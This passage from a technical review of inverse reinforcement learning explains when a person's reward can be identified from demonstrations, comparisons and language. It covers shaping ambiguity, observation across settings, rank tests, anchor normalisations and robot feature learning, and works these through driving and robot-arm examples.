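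I think this doesn't matter to people who build navigation services, because someone who asks for directions wants a good route, not a correct account of how the average driver weighs tolls against turns. A direction in the weights is weak because moving along it hardly changes what the person is likely to do in the recorded situations, so an error in that direction hardly affects the predicted behavior as long as the situations stay the same. For example, the walker with distractor costs still walked correctly.

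The reply doesn't cover forecasts for roads with different rules or different cars, or statements about what a particular person cares about. Huang and colleagues make several such statements. They describe one driver who moved to the right lane to overtake, a manoeuvre to which their model had given a probability of nearly 75%. Moving left would have slowed the car behind, and they explain that the driver "opposes imposing influence on others". The prediction was good, but to support the explanation they would need to observe the same driver where consideration and safety called for different lanes.

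## Observing the same person in different settings

If two rewards predict the same choices in one setting, a researcher can look for another setting where they predict different ones, such as a road where consideration and caution favour different lanes.

### How a second setting separates two rewards

With a discount factor of 0.9, the driver's choices behind the lorry showed only that w₁ + 9w₂ = 0.8, where w₁ is the weight on the act of overtaking and w₂ is the weight on each step of open road. Driver A's weights (−1, 0.2) and Driver B's weights (0.8, 0) both satisfy this equation.

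Suppose the researcher also watches the driver during roadworks, when overtaking one lorry only puts the driver behind another. The log-odds of overtaking then equal w₁ alone. If the driver overtakes 27% of the time, w₁ is −1, and the earlier equation gives w₂ = 0.2, so the driver is A.

Changing the discount factor also works. At 0.8, overtaking brings 4 discounted steps of open road instead of 9. Driver A then overtakes 45% of the time, so w₁ + 4w₂ = −0.2, and subtracting this from the first equation gives 5w₂ = 1. Researchers can't set a person's patience, but they can sometimes get the same effect by setting the chance that the task ends after each step. If that chance is 1/9 and the person gains and loses nothing afterwards, a discount factor of 0.9 acts like 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8.

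Two rewards are indistinguishable in one setting if they differ by a shaping term, and the formula for a shaping term contains that setting's discount factor and transition probabilities. To stay hidden in two settings, a change d in the reward must be a shaping term in both:

d(s,a) = h₁(s) − γ₁E₁[h₁(s′)] = h₂(s) − γ₂E₂[h₂(s′)]

Here E₁ and E₂ average over the next states in each setting. Constants always satisfy this condition, and Cao and colleagues call a pair of settings "value-distinguishing" if only constants do. They prove that if two softmax demonstrators have the same reward and act in such a pair, one in each setting, their behavior determines that reward up to a constant. With n states and m actions, the condition consists of nm equations in 2n unknowns, so usually only constants satisfy it if the actions have varied enough effects.

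They illustrated this with a simulated problem that has 10 states and 5 actions. They fitted rewards to the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

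In control problems with quadratic rewards, they show that a second discount factor is always enough. For the driver who corrects the car's position, the next position is s + a plus noise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the function h = s² produces the hidden change 0.1s² − 1.8sa − 0.9a², apart from a constant. With 0.8, it produces 0.2s² − 1.6sa − 0.8a², which is not a multiple of the first. The two changes produced by h = s are not multiples of each other either. With both discount factors, only the constant remains of the three null directions among the six features.

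These results assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it also depends on the next state, no change in the transition law makes the shaping terms of Ng, Harada and Russell identifiable, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

### Settings that differ in the right way

Observing the person in a new setting does not help identify the reward weights if the null direction stays the same. For example, a new road would not help if every overtake on it still had twice as much discomfort as speed gain.

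One menu that contains an overtake with a speed gain of 1 and a discomfort of 1 is enough. Suppose the driver, whose weights are (3, −1), can keep lane, take a rough overtake (speed gain 1, discomfort 2) or take this smooth one. The driver chooses them 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5% of the time. These are exactly the percentages from the original menu, where they gave the same equation twice. Here they give

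w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

w₁ + w₂ = 2

and the only solution is (3, −1). The driver's percentages haven't changed, but the options have.

Settings that differ only slightly lead to weak identification. If the driver behind the lorry has discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 in the two settings, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the log-odds causes an error of 0.02 in w₂. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error causes an error of 0.11 in w₂, more than half the true weight. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to error, as well as whether they have a unique solution.

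### A rank test for two settings

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check as stated, but *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Paul Rolland and colleagues, turns it into a calculation. Let I be the n-by-n identity matrix, and let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the transition probabilities between states when the demonstrator takes action a in settings 1 and 2. Multiplying I − γ₁T¹ₐ by a column of values h₁ gives the shaping term for action a in every state of setting 1. Placing the blocks I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side for each action, then stacking the results for all the actions, gives a single matrix.

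This matrix has nm rows and 2n columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank can't be higher, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the behavior. Each further setting adds n columns and raises the required rank by n.

The test is simpler if the two settings differ only in their discount factors. The researcher subtracts each action's transition matrix from that of a reference action, stacks the differences, and checks that the resulting matrix has rank n − 1. The same condition makes a state-only reward identifiable from a single demonstrator.

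The lorry example fails the test for an unrestricted reward. It has three states, so the rank would have to be 5, but it has only four state-action pairs and therefore four rows. With the two features, a second setting was enough. The version of the test for k features uses a larger matrix, with these two rows of blocks for each action:

| Comparison for action a | First n columns | Next n columns | Last k columns |
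|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 with setting 2 | I − γ₁T¹ₐ | I − γ₂T²ₐ | 0 |
| Setting 1 with the features | I − γ₁T¹ₐ | 0 | fₐ |

The block fₐ has one row per state and one column per feature, and holds each feature's value when the demonstrator takes action a. Each 0 is a block of zeros. The first n columns multiply h₁, the next n multiply h₂, and the last k multiply v, a change in the weights. If the matrix maps a nonzero vector (h₁, h₂, v) to zero, then changing the weights by v changes the reward by a shaping term in both settings.

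If the features are linearly independent and no weighted sum of them equals 1 everywhere, the weights are identifiable when the rank is 2n + k. If some weighted sum does equal 1 everywhere, the rank can be at most 2n + k − 1, and reaching that maximum identifies the reward up to a constant. For the lorry, with and without roadworks, the rank is 8, the maximum for three states and two features.

A researcher who already has the table D of long-run feature differences for each setting can stack the two tables as an equivalent check. The weights are identifiable exactly when the stacked table has rank k, because a direction is null for the stacked table only if it is null in both settings. For the lorry, the rows (1, 9) and (1, 0) have rank 2, so the weights are identifiable.

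Rolland and colleagues first tried the unrestricted test on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was the required 35 in every problem. They then used a grid of 100 squares in which each move had a fixed probability of not going as intended. Demonstrators who faced probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, with the same discount factor of 0.9, passed the test. Demonstrators on the same grid with different discount factors also passed. In both cases the calculation recovered the reward up to a constant, even though the reward included a different penalty for each direction of movement.

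### Estimated transitions

These calculations used the true transition probabilities, whereas researchers often have to estimate them. Small errors can raise the rank of a matrix, so a test on estimates can pass when the true matrix would fail. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test. Suppose every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, measured by the largest factor by which their difference can stretch a vector. The unrestricted reward is certainly identifiable up to a constant if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds

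ε · √(2m) · max(γ₁, γ₂)

With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε. The smallest singular value doesn't matter because it corresponds to the constant.

The error ε shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled transitions. For a grid of 100 squares and four moves, the formula requires about 450 million sampled transitions per move to guarantee an ε below 0.01 with 95% probability. This is probably more than a grid needs, since a move can lead to only a few squares. Still, working out the transitions from the rules of the task, when possible, is much better than estimating them.

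### Weather cannot be identified in any climate

Some ambiguity remains in every setting. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify an unrestricted reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the demonstrator's actions and the rest of the state. Economists call such a part exogenous.

Their proof constructs a second hidden direction in the rank test, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Let e be the weather, and add to every reward a bonus c(e) that depends only on it. In setting i, let hᵢ(e) be the expected discounted total of this bonus when the weather starts at e. The total equals the current bonus plus the discounted total from the next step on, so

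c(e) = hᵢ(e) − γᵢEᵢ[hᵢ(e′)]

The expectation is the same for every action, because no action affects the weather. The bonus is therefore a shaping term in setting i. The same argument applies to every setting, even if the settings differ in both climate and discount factor.

In the earlier rain example, a bonus of 1 for each rainy step is worth 6.1 to someone who starts in rain and 3.9 to someone who starts in dry weather. In a climate where each step is equally likely to be wet or dry, the bonus is worth 5.5 and 4.5 respectively. How the person drives doesn't change these totals in either climate. If the weather can take q values, there are q − 1 hidden directions of this kind besides the constant.

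Restricting the features can remove the problem. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls by itself. The model had 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, giving 400 states. With an unrestricted reward and two firms facing different amounts of uncertainty about productivity, the rank was 552, far below the required 799. The researchers then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three features: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The rank rose to 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

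The restriction works because no weighted sum of these features depends on productivity alone. It assumes that the firm values high productivity only for the sales it brings. This is reasonable for a firm, but a similar assumption about people and rain would be much harder to defend. If the researcher added a feature for high productivity itself, its weight would again be unidentifiable, no matter how many firms they observed.

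### Predicting choices without knowing the weights

Predicting behaviour in a new setting may not require removing all the ambiguity about the reward. Rolland and colleagues say that two observed settings generalise to a third if every reward that fits both demonstrators gives the right behaviour in the third. They prove that this holds exactly when adding the new setting to the matrix raises its rank by n, which means that a demonstrator in the new setting would not narrow down the reward any further.

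The original overtaking menu shows the difference between the two aims. Weights of (3, −1) and (5, −2) both fit the driver's choices. Both give a reward of 3 to an overtake with a speed gain of 3 and a discomfort of 6, so the researcher can predict that the driver would choose it over keeping lane 95% of the time. Their predictions differ only for overtakes with another ratio of speed gain to discomfort, such as the smooth one.

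Rolland and colleagues tested this idea on a grid where wind from one of four directions pushes the demonstrator an extra step. The demonstrator's actions do not affect the wind, so the reward is never identifiable. Adding demonstrators, each acting under a different distribution of winds, reduced the ambiguity until there were four. Adding more made no difference. Any reward that fitted all four gave the right policy for new wind distributions. Rolland and colleagues suggest that the number of demonstrators needed is linked to the number of wind directions. In the firm example, the unrestricted reward also predicted investment correctly in a far more volatile environment, although it was not the true reward.

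For the same reason, we don't need to know whether a driver likes rain to predict how they will drive in a new climate, because they still can't control the rain. We would need to know it to predict whether they would move to a drier town.

Changing only the discount factor is less reliable. Behaviour observed under two discount factors is enough to predict behaviour under any other if some action has the same effect whether it comes just before or just after any other action. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions in which the order of actions matters and the prediction can fail. On the windy grid, two discount factors were enough even though order matters at the edges.

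Economists ask the same question about policy forecasts. Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues showed in 2021 that some forecasts are identifiable even when the reward isn't. For example, if the researcher knows that a fee for overtaking the lorry lowers the reward by 0.5, the forecast is that both Driver A and Driver B would overtake 57% of the time. But if a change halves the value of each step on the open road, the forecast depends on which driver the researcher is studying, because Driver A would overtake 48% of the time and Driver B still 69%.

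The Danish car-tax study that Rawat and Rust describe had data from only one long-standing tax regime, so it had to rely on assumptions about what car owners value for some of the information that a second regime could have provided.

### Choosing the settings deliberately

The researcher may be able to choose which settings to observe. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this in 2016, and again with Nan Jiang in 2017. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of this work, observing an optimal demonstrator in several suitably chosen settings can identify a state-only reward up to a constant and a change of scale.

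Cao and colleagues contrast this with their own result, in which two settings are typically enough. The difference is largely due to the softmax assumption, which gives equations instead of inequalities. For the optimal driver whose choices put the ratio of the weights between 2 and 3, ten more well-chosen overtakes would narrow that interval to a width of about 0.001, while ten chosen without regard to the interval might not narrow it at all.

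The researcher can also be part of the setting. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a way of acting and a follower responds. The follower chooses by softmax, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. The leader wants to learn those weights so it can choose well against the follower.

Suppose a poacher hunts in either the west or the east of a park that a ranger patrols. The west has one more unit of game, but the current patrol makes capture there 50 percentage points more likely. The poacher goes west half the time. Weights of 2 on game and −4 on the chance of capture fit this, since 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, but so do weights of zero on both. A ranger who assumed both weights were zero would see no point in moving the patrol, because it wouldn't change where the poacher hunts. If the ranger reduces the difference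 in risk to 25 points and the poacher then goes west 73% of the time, only the weights of 2 and −4 fit both observations.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that this problem can persist even with unlimited data. In some games, no matter which fixed policy the leader uses while learning, no method can guarantee with more than 50% probability that the leader's later loss will be below a certain level. Their method instead changes the leader's policy every round, choosing the one that should be most informative given the current estimate of the weights. After a warm-up period, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate.

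The warm-up can be long because its guaranteed length grows with exp(2x), where x is the largest allowed size of the weights divided by the noise level. Raising x from 1 to 5 multiplies this factor by about 3,000. This is the same problem as before, that a driver who almost never makes a mistake reveals little about the size of the weights.

In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or beat every alternative Bergerault and colleagues tried, including some that learned from a leader who already played an equilibrium strategy. No state carries over between rounds in these games, and they leave longer-term planning as an open problem. A real poacher might also notice that the ranger was experimenting and act differently.

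### Fixing one reward in advance

If the researcher can't vary the setting, a common substitute is an anchor action. Kang gives a short proof that knowing one action's reward in every state identifies all the other rewards. Suppose the anchor action a₀ always has a reward of zero, and the noise level is 1. The log of its probability is then γE[V(s′)] − V(s), so

V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)]

where the average is over the states that follow a₀. The values V are the only unknowns, and the equation has a single solution because γ is below 1. Once the researcher knows V, the single-setting formula gives the reward of every other action.

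Such an assumption can be credible for serialised fiction. At the end of each chapter, a reader either reads on or quits the story for good. A reader who quits returns to ordinary life, which is probably much the same whichever chapter came last. If quitting is worth zero now and later, the value of being at a chapter break is −log π(quit).

Suppose readers quit 10% of the time at one break and 5% of the time at the next. The values of these two points are 2.30 and 3.00. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for reading the chapter between them is

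log 0.9 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 3.00 ≈ −0.50

The chapter itself seems to be a chore, which readers put up with for the sake of what follows.

A false anchor can reverse this conclusion. Suppose the chapter ends on a cliffhanger, so that quitting at the second break has a reward of −1. The value of reaching that break is then about 2.00 instead of 3.00, and the reward for the chapter is +0.40. In this case, readers enjoyed the chapter and stayed afterwards partly because quitting would have been unpleasant. Both accounts fit the quitting rates perfectly. If quitting had a reward of −1 at every break, assuming that quitting has a reward of zero would overstate each chapter's reward by only 0.1.

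Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction. This is right when we fit behaviour in one setting, because for any softmax policy there is a reward with the assumed anchor that fits it. But when we interpret the reward, or use it to predict behaviour under new transition probabilities, the anchor is a factual claim about the person. In the example, a forecast based on the false anchor would be wrong if the author moved the cliffhanger.

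van der Laan and colleagues show that anchors belong to a wider family of rules. The researcher chooses weights for averaging over the actions in each state, and states what the average reward there must be. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor. Weighting all the actions equally and setting the average to zero gives another common rule. Each rule in the family picks exactly one reward from those that fit.

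The zero-average rule is convenient, but it rarely describes a person plausibly. In the lorry example, following the lorry and driving on the open road are states with only one action each, so the rule sets both rewards to zero. It then gives overtaking a reward of 0.4 and keeping lane −0.4. Even if the driver is really A, these rewards describe someone like B, who enjoys overtaking and is indifferent to the open road. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead set the average using other data in which they observe some rewards directly.

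### Whether people meet the conditions

The experiments above used simulated demonstrators that were given the same reward in every setting. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow the softmax model exactly. Their rank test also covers some other smooth rules for choosing actions, but not a demonstrator who always takes the best action, or who does so except for occasional random slips.

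People may also want different things in different settings. Suppose the driver's weights are (3, −1) when choosing from the original menu, but (4, −1) on the day the researcher provides the smoother car, because the driver is in a hurry. The original menu gives w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and the smooth overtake gives w₁ + w₂ = 3. Solving the two equations together gives weights of (5, −2), which fit both sets of choices perfectly but are wrong for both days. The weight on discomfort comes out as −2, although it was −1 each time.

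The error is easier to notice in a larger problem. In Rolland and colleagues' random problems, two policies supply 90 equations, of which only 35 are independent constraints on the unknown values. The other 55 combinations of equations can serve as checks, which would usually fail if the two rewards were different. A problem with two weights and two log-odds has no spare equations to use as checks.

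This concern is greatest when a study compares different people instead of observing one person in different settings. Two people with different discount factors may well differ in other ways too. Even a serial's readership changes from chapter to chapter, because the less interested readers leave first. The rate of quitting may therefore fall because the remaining readers are more interested, rather than because the story is improving.

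The method also assumes that people know what their actions will lead to. If Driver A hasn't noticed the roadworks and expects open road beyond the lorry, they will still overtake 69% of the time. The researcher, who knows about the roadworks, will conclude that w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0, and will mistake Driver A for Driver B. New settings are useful because actions have different consequences there, but this also makes people likely to misjudge those consequences at first.

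Waiting until people have learned about the new setting carries a different risk, since their old habits may carry over or their tastes may change. Suppose Driver A knows about the roadworks but acts out of habit half the time, overtaking at the old rate, and thinks afresh the other half. Driver A then overtakes 48% of the time overall. The researcher would infer weights of about −0.08 on overtaking and 0.10 on the open road, so the estimated dislike of overtaking would almost disappear and the estimated value of the open road would be half its true size. The researcher could include the driver's previous choice in the state and add a feature for repeating it, but the data would then have to identify that feature's weight too.

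As a precaution, the researcher can observe the driver on the original road again afterwards. If the driver overtakes the lorry as often as before, a lasting change in taste is less likely. This check can't rule out that the driver's taste depends on the road, or that the driver never noticed the roadworks. To rule out the second possibility, the researcher needs to find out what the driver believed, and asking may be easier than inferring it from more driving.

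## Asking people questions and learning new features

If a researcher can't tell from a driver's choices how much the driver dislikes discomfort, they can show the driver recordings of two overtakes and ask which one the driver prefers. The answer gives the same kind of information about the weights as an observed choice, but the researcher decides which two options to show.

### Comparing two recorded runs

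Let F(A) and F(B) be the feature totals of two recorded runs, A and B. Researchers usually assume a softmax here too. With a noise level of 1, the person prefers A with probability

exp(w·F(A)) / [exp(w·F(A)) + exp(w·F(B))]

so the log-odds of preferring A are

w·[F(A) − F(B)]

Each question adds the row F(A) − F(B) to a table like D, and the weights are identifiable exactly when the table has rank k. The researcher doesn't need transition probabilities or a correction for later noise, because runs A and B are already complete.

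On the driver's original menu, every row was a multiple of (1, 2). With recordings, the researcher can choose the rows. If two overtakes have the same speed gain but differ by 1 in discomfort, a driver with weights (3, −1) prefers the smoother one 73% of the time, which gives w₂ = −1. If they have the same discomfort but differ by 1 in speed gain, the driver prefers the faster one 95% of the time, which gives w₁ = 3. A simulator can show such pairs even if no car on the road could produce them.

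The best question is one whose answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the researcher knew the weights. If H is entropy, the expected information from a question is

H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

For example, the weights (3, −1) and (5, −2) both fit the original menu. An overtake with a speed gain of 4 and a discomfort of 11 separates them well, because a driver with the first weights would prefer it to keeping lane 73% of the time, while a driver with the second would prefer it only 12% of the time.

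A physical correction is also a comparison, but the person chooses how the two paths differ. When someone pushes a robot arm off its planned path, the researcher can treat the new path as better than the old one. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use such comparisons to train a reward that scores a demonstration higher than slightly distorted copies of it, a correction higher than the motion it replaced, and a preferred run higher than the rejected one.

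A push often changes several features at once. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) therefore updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, citing earlier evidence that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. If the person meant to correct a different feature, the method updates the wrong weight.

### What comparisons determine that demonstrations leave open

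*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out what unlimited data of each kind would leave undetermined if every transition could have its own reward. It assumes that the researcher knows the setting and the noise level. The reward may also depend on the next state, so the shaping terms are the original ones of Ng, Harada and Russell. Leaving aside transitions that are impossible or that no run can reach, the results are:

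| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Choices of a softmax demonstrator | Shaping terms, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible next states |
| Softmax comparisons of complete runs | Shaping terms with the same h in every starting state |
| Softmax comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over complete runs | Shaping terms with the same h in every starting state, and the scale |

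Asking people to compare complete runs makes it possible to identify their weight on the weather. If two recorded drives differ only in that one has two more rainy steps, a driver with a weight of −1 on rain chooses the drier one 88% of the time.

Complete runs give the equation w₁ + 9w₂ = 0.8 again, so they don't help with the lorry, but short clips do. When shown ten steps of open road and ten steps behind the lorry, Driver A prefers the open road 79% of the time and Driver B prefers it 50% of the time.

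This depends on people judging only what is in the clip. Suppose the researcher shows Driver A one clip of the overtaking manoeuvre and one of keeping lane. If Driver A judges only what the clips show, the manoeuvre lowers the reward by 1, and Driver A prefers it 27% of the time. If Driver A also considers the open road that would follow, the figure is 69%. The researcher would infer a weight of 0.8 on overtaking and mistake Driver A for Driver B.

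The results also depend on the softmax noise. If people always pick the run with the higher total, their answers reveal only how they rank the runs. A ranking of three outcomes as good, fair and bad doesn't show whether someone would prefer the fair outcome to an even chance of the good or the bad one. Asking people to choose between such lotteries reveals the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes, without relying on people's mistakes. A short list of features also helps, because the researcher can vary how much discomfort comes with each unit of speed until the person's preference switches.

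The paper proves that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity about the reward when each rules out some rewards that the other does not. It adds that most kinds seem to have similar ambiguities within one setting. For example, unlimited comparisons of complete runs would make demonstrations from the same setting redundant. The practical reason to combine comparisons with demonstrations is that a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so demonstrations give a rough estimate more quickly.

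### Asking for demonstrations of neglected features

People who demonstrate a task sometimes lose track of something they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature an attention level βᵢ, so that the probability of a run is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ Fᵢ)

If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about wᵢ. Their method looks for such features and asks about them:

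1. Compute how much each feature's total varies across the first demonstrations.
2. Compare this variance with the variances produced by simulated demonstrators, some of whom optimise the feature and some of whom ignore it.
3. Find the most probable set of neglected features, after using a language model to discard any that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task.
4. Tell the person which features are uncertain and ask for demonstrations that focus on them.
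5. Fit one set of weights to both batches, assuming low attention to the flagged features in the first batch and to all the others in the second.

In the main simulation, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The four features were the distances to the laptop and the person, the height above the table and how upright the cup was. Simulated people gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two features, then up to five more on request. In all four cases where one feature was ignored, the method recovered more of the true reward than asking about random features did. When two were ignored, its advantage depended on which two.

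Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand. Before giving three demonstrations per task, participants heard a general request, watched the robot's current attempt, or heard which feature was uncertain. The feature named in the last condition was always the correct one, so the study didn't test the detection step. On a normalised scale, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, while the general request lowered it by 0.018 and showing the robot's attempt lowered it by 0.016.

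Most of this gain seems to come from step 5. When the researchers fitted the same demonstrations without the attention levels, naming the feature lowered the reward by 0.017. When they used the attention levels in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Participants who heard the feature's name stayed only slightly farther from the laptop or the person on average. The request may therefore help mainly because the researcher then knows what the person was trying to show.

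### Aiming questions at neglected features

Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature once may struggle again. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), by the same researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The method first summarises what the initial demonstrations imply about the weights as a normal distribution. It then keeps the estimates for features the person attended to, replaces those for neglected features with a flat prior, and holds the weights near zero for features that a language model judges irrelevant.

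The method then picks the most informative question at each step. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, it tends to show the person runs that differ in those features. It can also indicate which features to focus on.

The simulations covered 20 cases in two scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors. After five questions, the edited prior gave a 13.0% higher reward than standard preference learning did, which keeps the original estimates. After ten, the advantage was 11.3%. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the simulated person had neglected both the distance to a bystander and whether a utensil pointed at the bystander. Suppressing only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, so a large part of the benefit came from discarding misleading estimates.

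If the method mistakenly flags a feature that the person demonstrated well, discarding the estimate for that feature makes the learned reward worse until the person's answers replace the lost information.

Telling people to focus on one feature also has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward improved over the first few questions and then declined. A driver who attends only to discomfort will prefer the smoother ride however slow it is. This choice shows that they dislike discomfort, but gives little information about how much speed they would give up to avoid it. One participant in the user study also reported being unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

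In that study, 12 participants each answered ten questions per task, with and without the edited prior and with and without the explanation. The edited prior and the explanation each significantly improved the reward, and they worked best together. Explanations also reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But a simulated demonstrator supplied the initial demonstrations, and the researchers gave the method the true list of neglected features and told participants all four goals. The study therefore shows that people can convey a reward they have been given, which is easier than finding out what they value.

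### Neglect or indifference

Both methods take wide variation in a feature as a sign that the person may have neglected it. But someone who doesn't care about a feature will also let it vary. In the formula for the demonstrations, βᵢ and wᵢ appear only as a product, so zero attention and zero weight predict the same behaviour. Merker and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they ask the person. Their simulated examples of neglect come from demonstrators who act as if the feature had no weight, so the variance test can't distinguish neglect from indifference.

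In practice, the distinction mostly depends on the language model, which removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about. The methods treat the remaining high-variance features as neglected. This can fail for anyone who differs from the typical person, such as the owner of an old laptop who wouldn't mind a spill. The user studies couldn't detect such failures because the researchers had told every participant to care about all four features.

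Variance can also mislead when features are correlated. On the driver's original menu, the variance of discomfort is 1.70 both for a driver with weights (3, −1), who dislikes discomfort, and for one with weights (1, 0), who is indifferent to it. Low variance is also an unreliable sign of attention. A feature may hardly vary because the training situations did not allow it to, which Merker and colleagues list as one cause of poor supervision. Their test would tend to count that feature as well attended.

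A follow-up question can establish whether a person cares about a feature if they feel free to say that they don't. An indifferent person who compares runs that differ only in distance to the laptop should choose each about half the time. But if they are told to focus on the laptop, they may assume that distance is supposed to matter and choose the farther run every time. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether the feature matters. This would test the premise directly and take one sentence, so it seems worth doing before either method collects more data.

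### Using language to rule out features

People can also state what matters before or after giving a demonstration. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model uses the instruction to mark which of 19 measurements of the robot and its surroundings are relevant. The reward is a neural network that takes all 19 as input. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant measurement in turn and penalises the network if the reward changes.

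In simulation, preferences depended on up to five properties of the robot's path, and the person could want more of each one, want less of it or ignore it. The researchers tested how often the learned reward picked the better of two runs. A method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the new method to do equally well. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the gap between the best run and the ideal was 44.8% smaller for the new method than for the other method.

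The results depend on the language model's judgement. With clear instructions, it marked every relevant measurement, but 21% of those it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", 47% were irrelevant and it missed 9% of the relevant ones. Hwang and colleagues reduced the share of irrelevant measurements by asking a second model to compare the demonstration with the shortest path and work out what the person meant. It found the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Deleting the unmarked measurements worked badly with these imperfect marks, whereas the penalty still let the network make some use of a measurement that the model had wrongly excluded.

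Marking a feature as irrelevant sets its weight to zero, just as leaving it off the list would. Suppose the busy-motorway driver says, "Go fast, but keep away from other cars," and the language model marks discomfort as irrelevant. The researcher then gets weights of 3 on speed and −4 on closeness. These fit the motorway choices, but the weight on closeness includes the driver's dislike of discomfort. A better language model would misinterpret fewer instructions, but it still couldn't detect a dislike that the driver didn't mention.

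### Teaching a missing feature

Language can only select from features the robot already measures. If a relevant feature is missing, a person may be able to teach it. In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot asks for "feature traces" when its existing features fit a person's correction poorly. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it steadily away. Closeness should fall at every step, so a trace with 31 states gives 465 ordered pairs. A neural network learns a feature that follows these orderings and has similar values across the starts of all traces and across their ends. The robot adds the feature to its list and then fits its weight.

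Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features in an online simulator, with ten traces each. The features they taught were much closer to the true ones than untrained networks were. When one feature was missing, adding a user's version gave a more accurate reward than training a network on expert demonstrations and the known features. When the researchers built the whole reward from user-taught features, they found no reliable advantage. In both tests, experts supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights, so the participants only had to teach the features.

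Traces determine how a feature orders states, but not the feature's shape. Suppose closeness c runs from 1 directly above the laptop to 0 at a distance of 30 centimetres. Every trace that ranks states by c also ranks them by c². If later demonstrations show only that passing at c = 0.5 lowers the reward by 2, the weight is −4 on c or −8 on c². Passing directly above the laptop then lowers the reward by 4 or 8, respectively. Both models rank the states correctly and fit the data. Demonstrations at other distances would distinguish between them.

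A learned feature still depends on some choices made by hand, such as the network's inputs. The researchers found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together because of accidental correlations, so they report results from training on one or the other.

### Selecting features automatically, or doing without them

Bobu and colleagues review several attempts to find features from demonstrations alone. In 2007 Nathan Ratliff and colleagues trained regression trees to separate expert runs from others, and in 2010 Sergey Levine and colleagues built logical combinations of simple features. Both methods still needed a hand-made pool of basic features. In 2012 Paul Vernaza and Andrew Bagnell applied principal component analysis, which usually keeps the directions in which data vary most. The variance test rests on almost the opposite assumption, since the tilt of a cup hardly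 varies when someone is careful to hold it level. In 2013 Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim used Bayesian methods to infer features and weights together.

A feature selection method can use only the information in the demonstrations, so no method could determine from the busy motorway demonstrations whether to include discomfort or closeness as a feature.

Mehta and Losey drop the feature list and train neural networks to map the robot's state directly to a reward. They tested this on 500 simulated people whose rewards depended on three features. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and answered ten preference questions. The networks, which were given none of the features, did worse than a method given all three. They did better than the same method given only two, whose performance got worse with more answers because it attributed every preference to those two features.

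In a separate study, 15 people each taught a real robot arm one of three tasks using two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. The arm completed two of the tasks more accurately with the networks than with two of the three rival methods, and it completed the other task more accurately than with any of the three. None of the methods had predefined features.

These results seem to conflict with those of Bobu and colleagues, who found that teaching features separately works better than training a network on raw states. Mehta and Losey tested that method against their own, and theirs did better when a feature was missing. This may be partly because Mehta and Losey trained their networks on corrections as well as a demonstration, while Bobu and colleagues' network had only demonstrations. The two groups' measurements also differed. Mehta and Losey measured how well the robot performed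 the task it had been taught. Bobu and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true one across 10,000 states, many of them far from the training data, which better tests whether the learned reward generalizes.

A flexible network is less likely than a short list of features to leave out something important, but it brings back the ambiguity that the list removed. If the network can represent any function of the state and action, it can represent every shaping term, so demonstrations in one setting again leave one number per state undetermined. The network's starting point and training procedure then influence which reward it learns.

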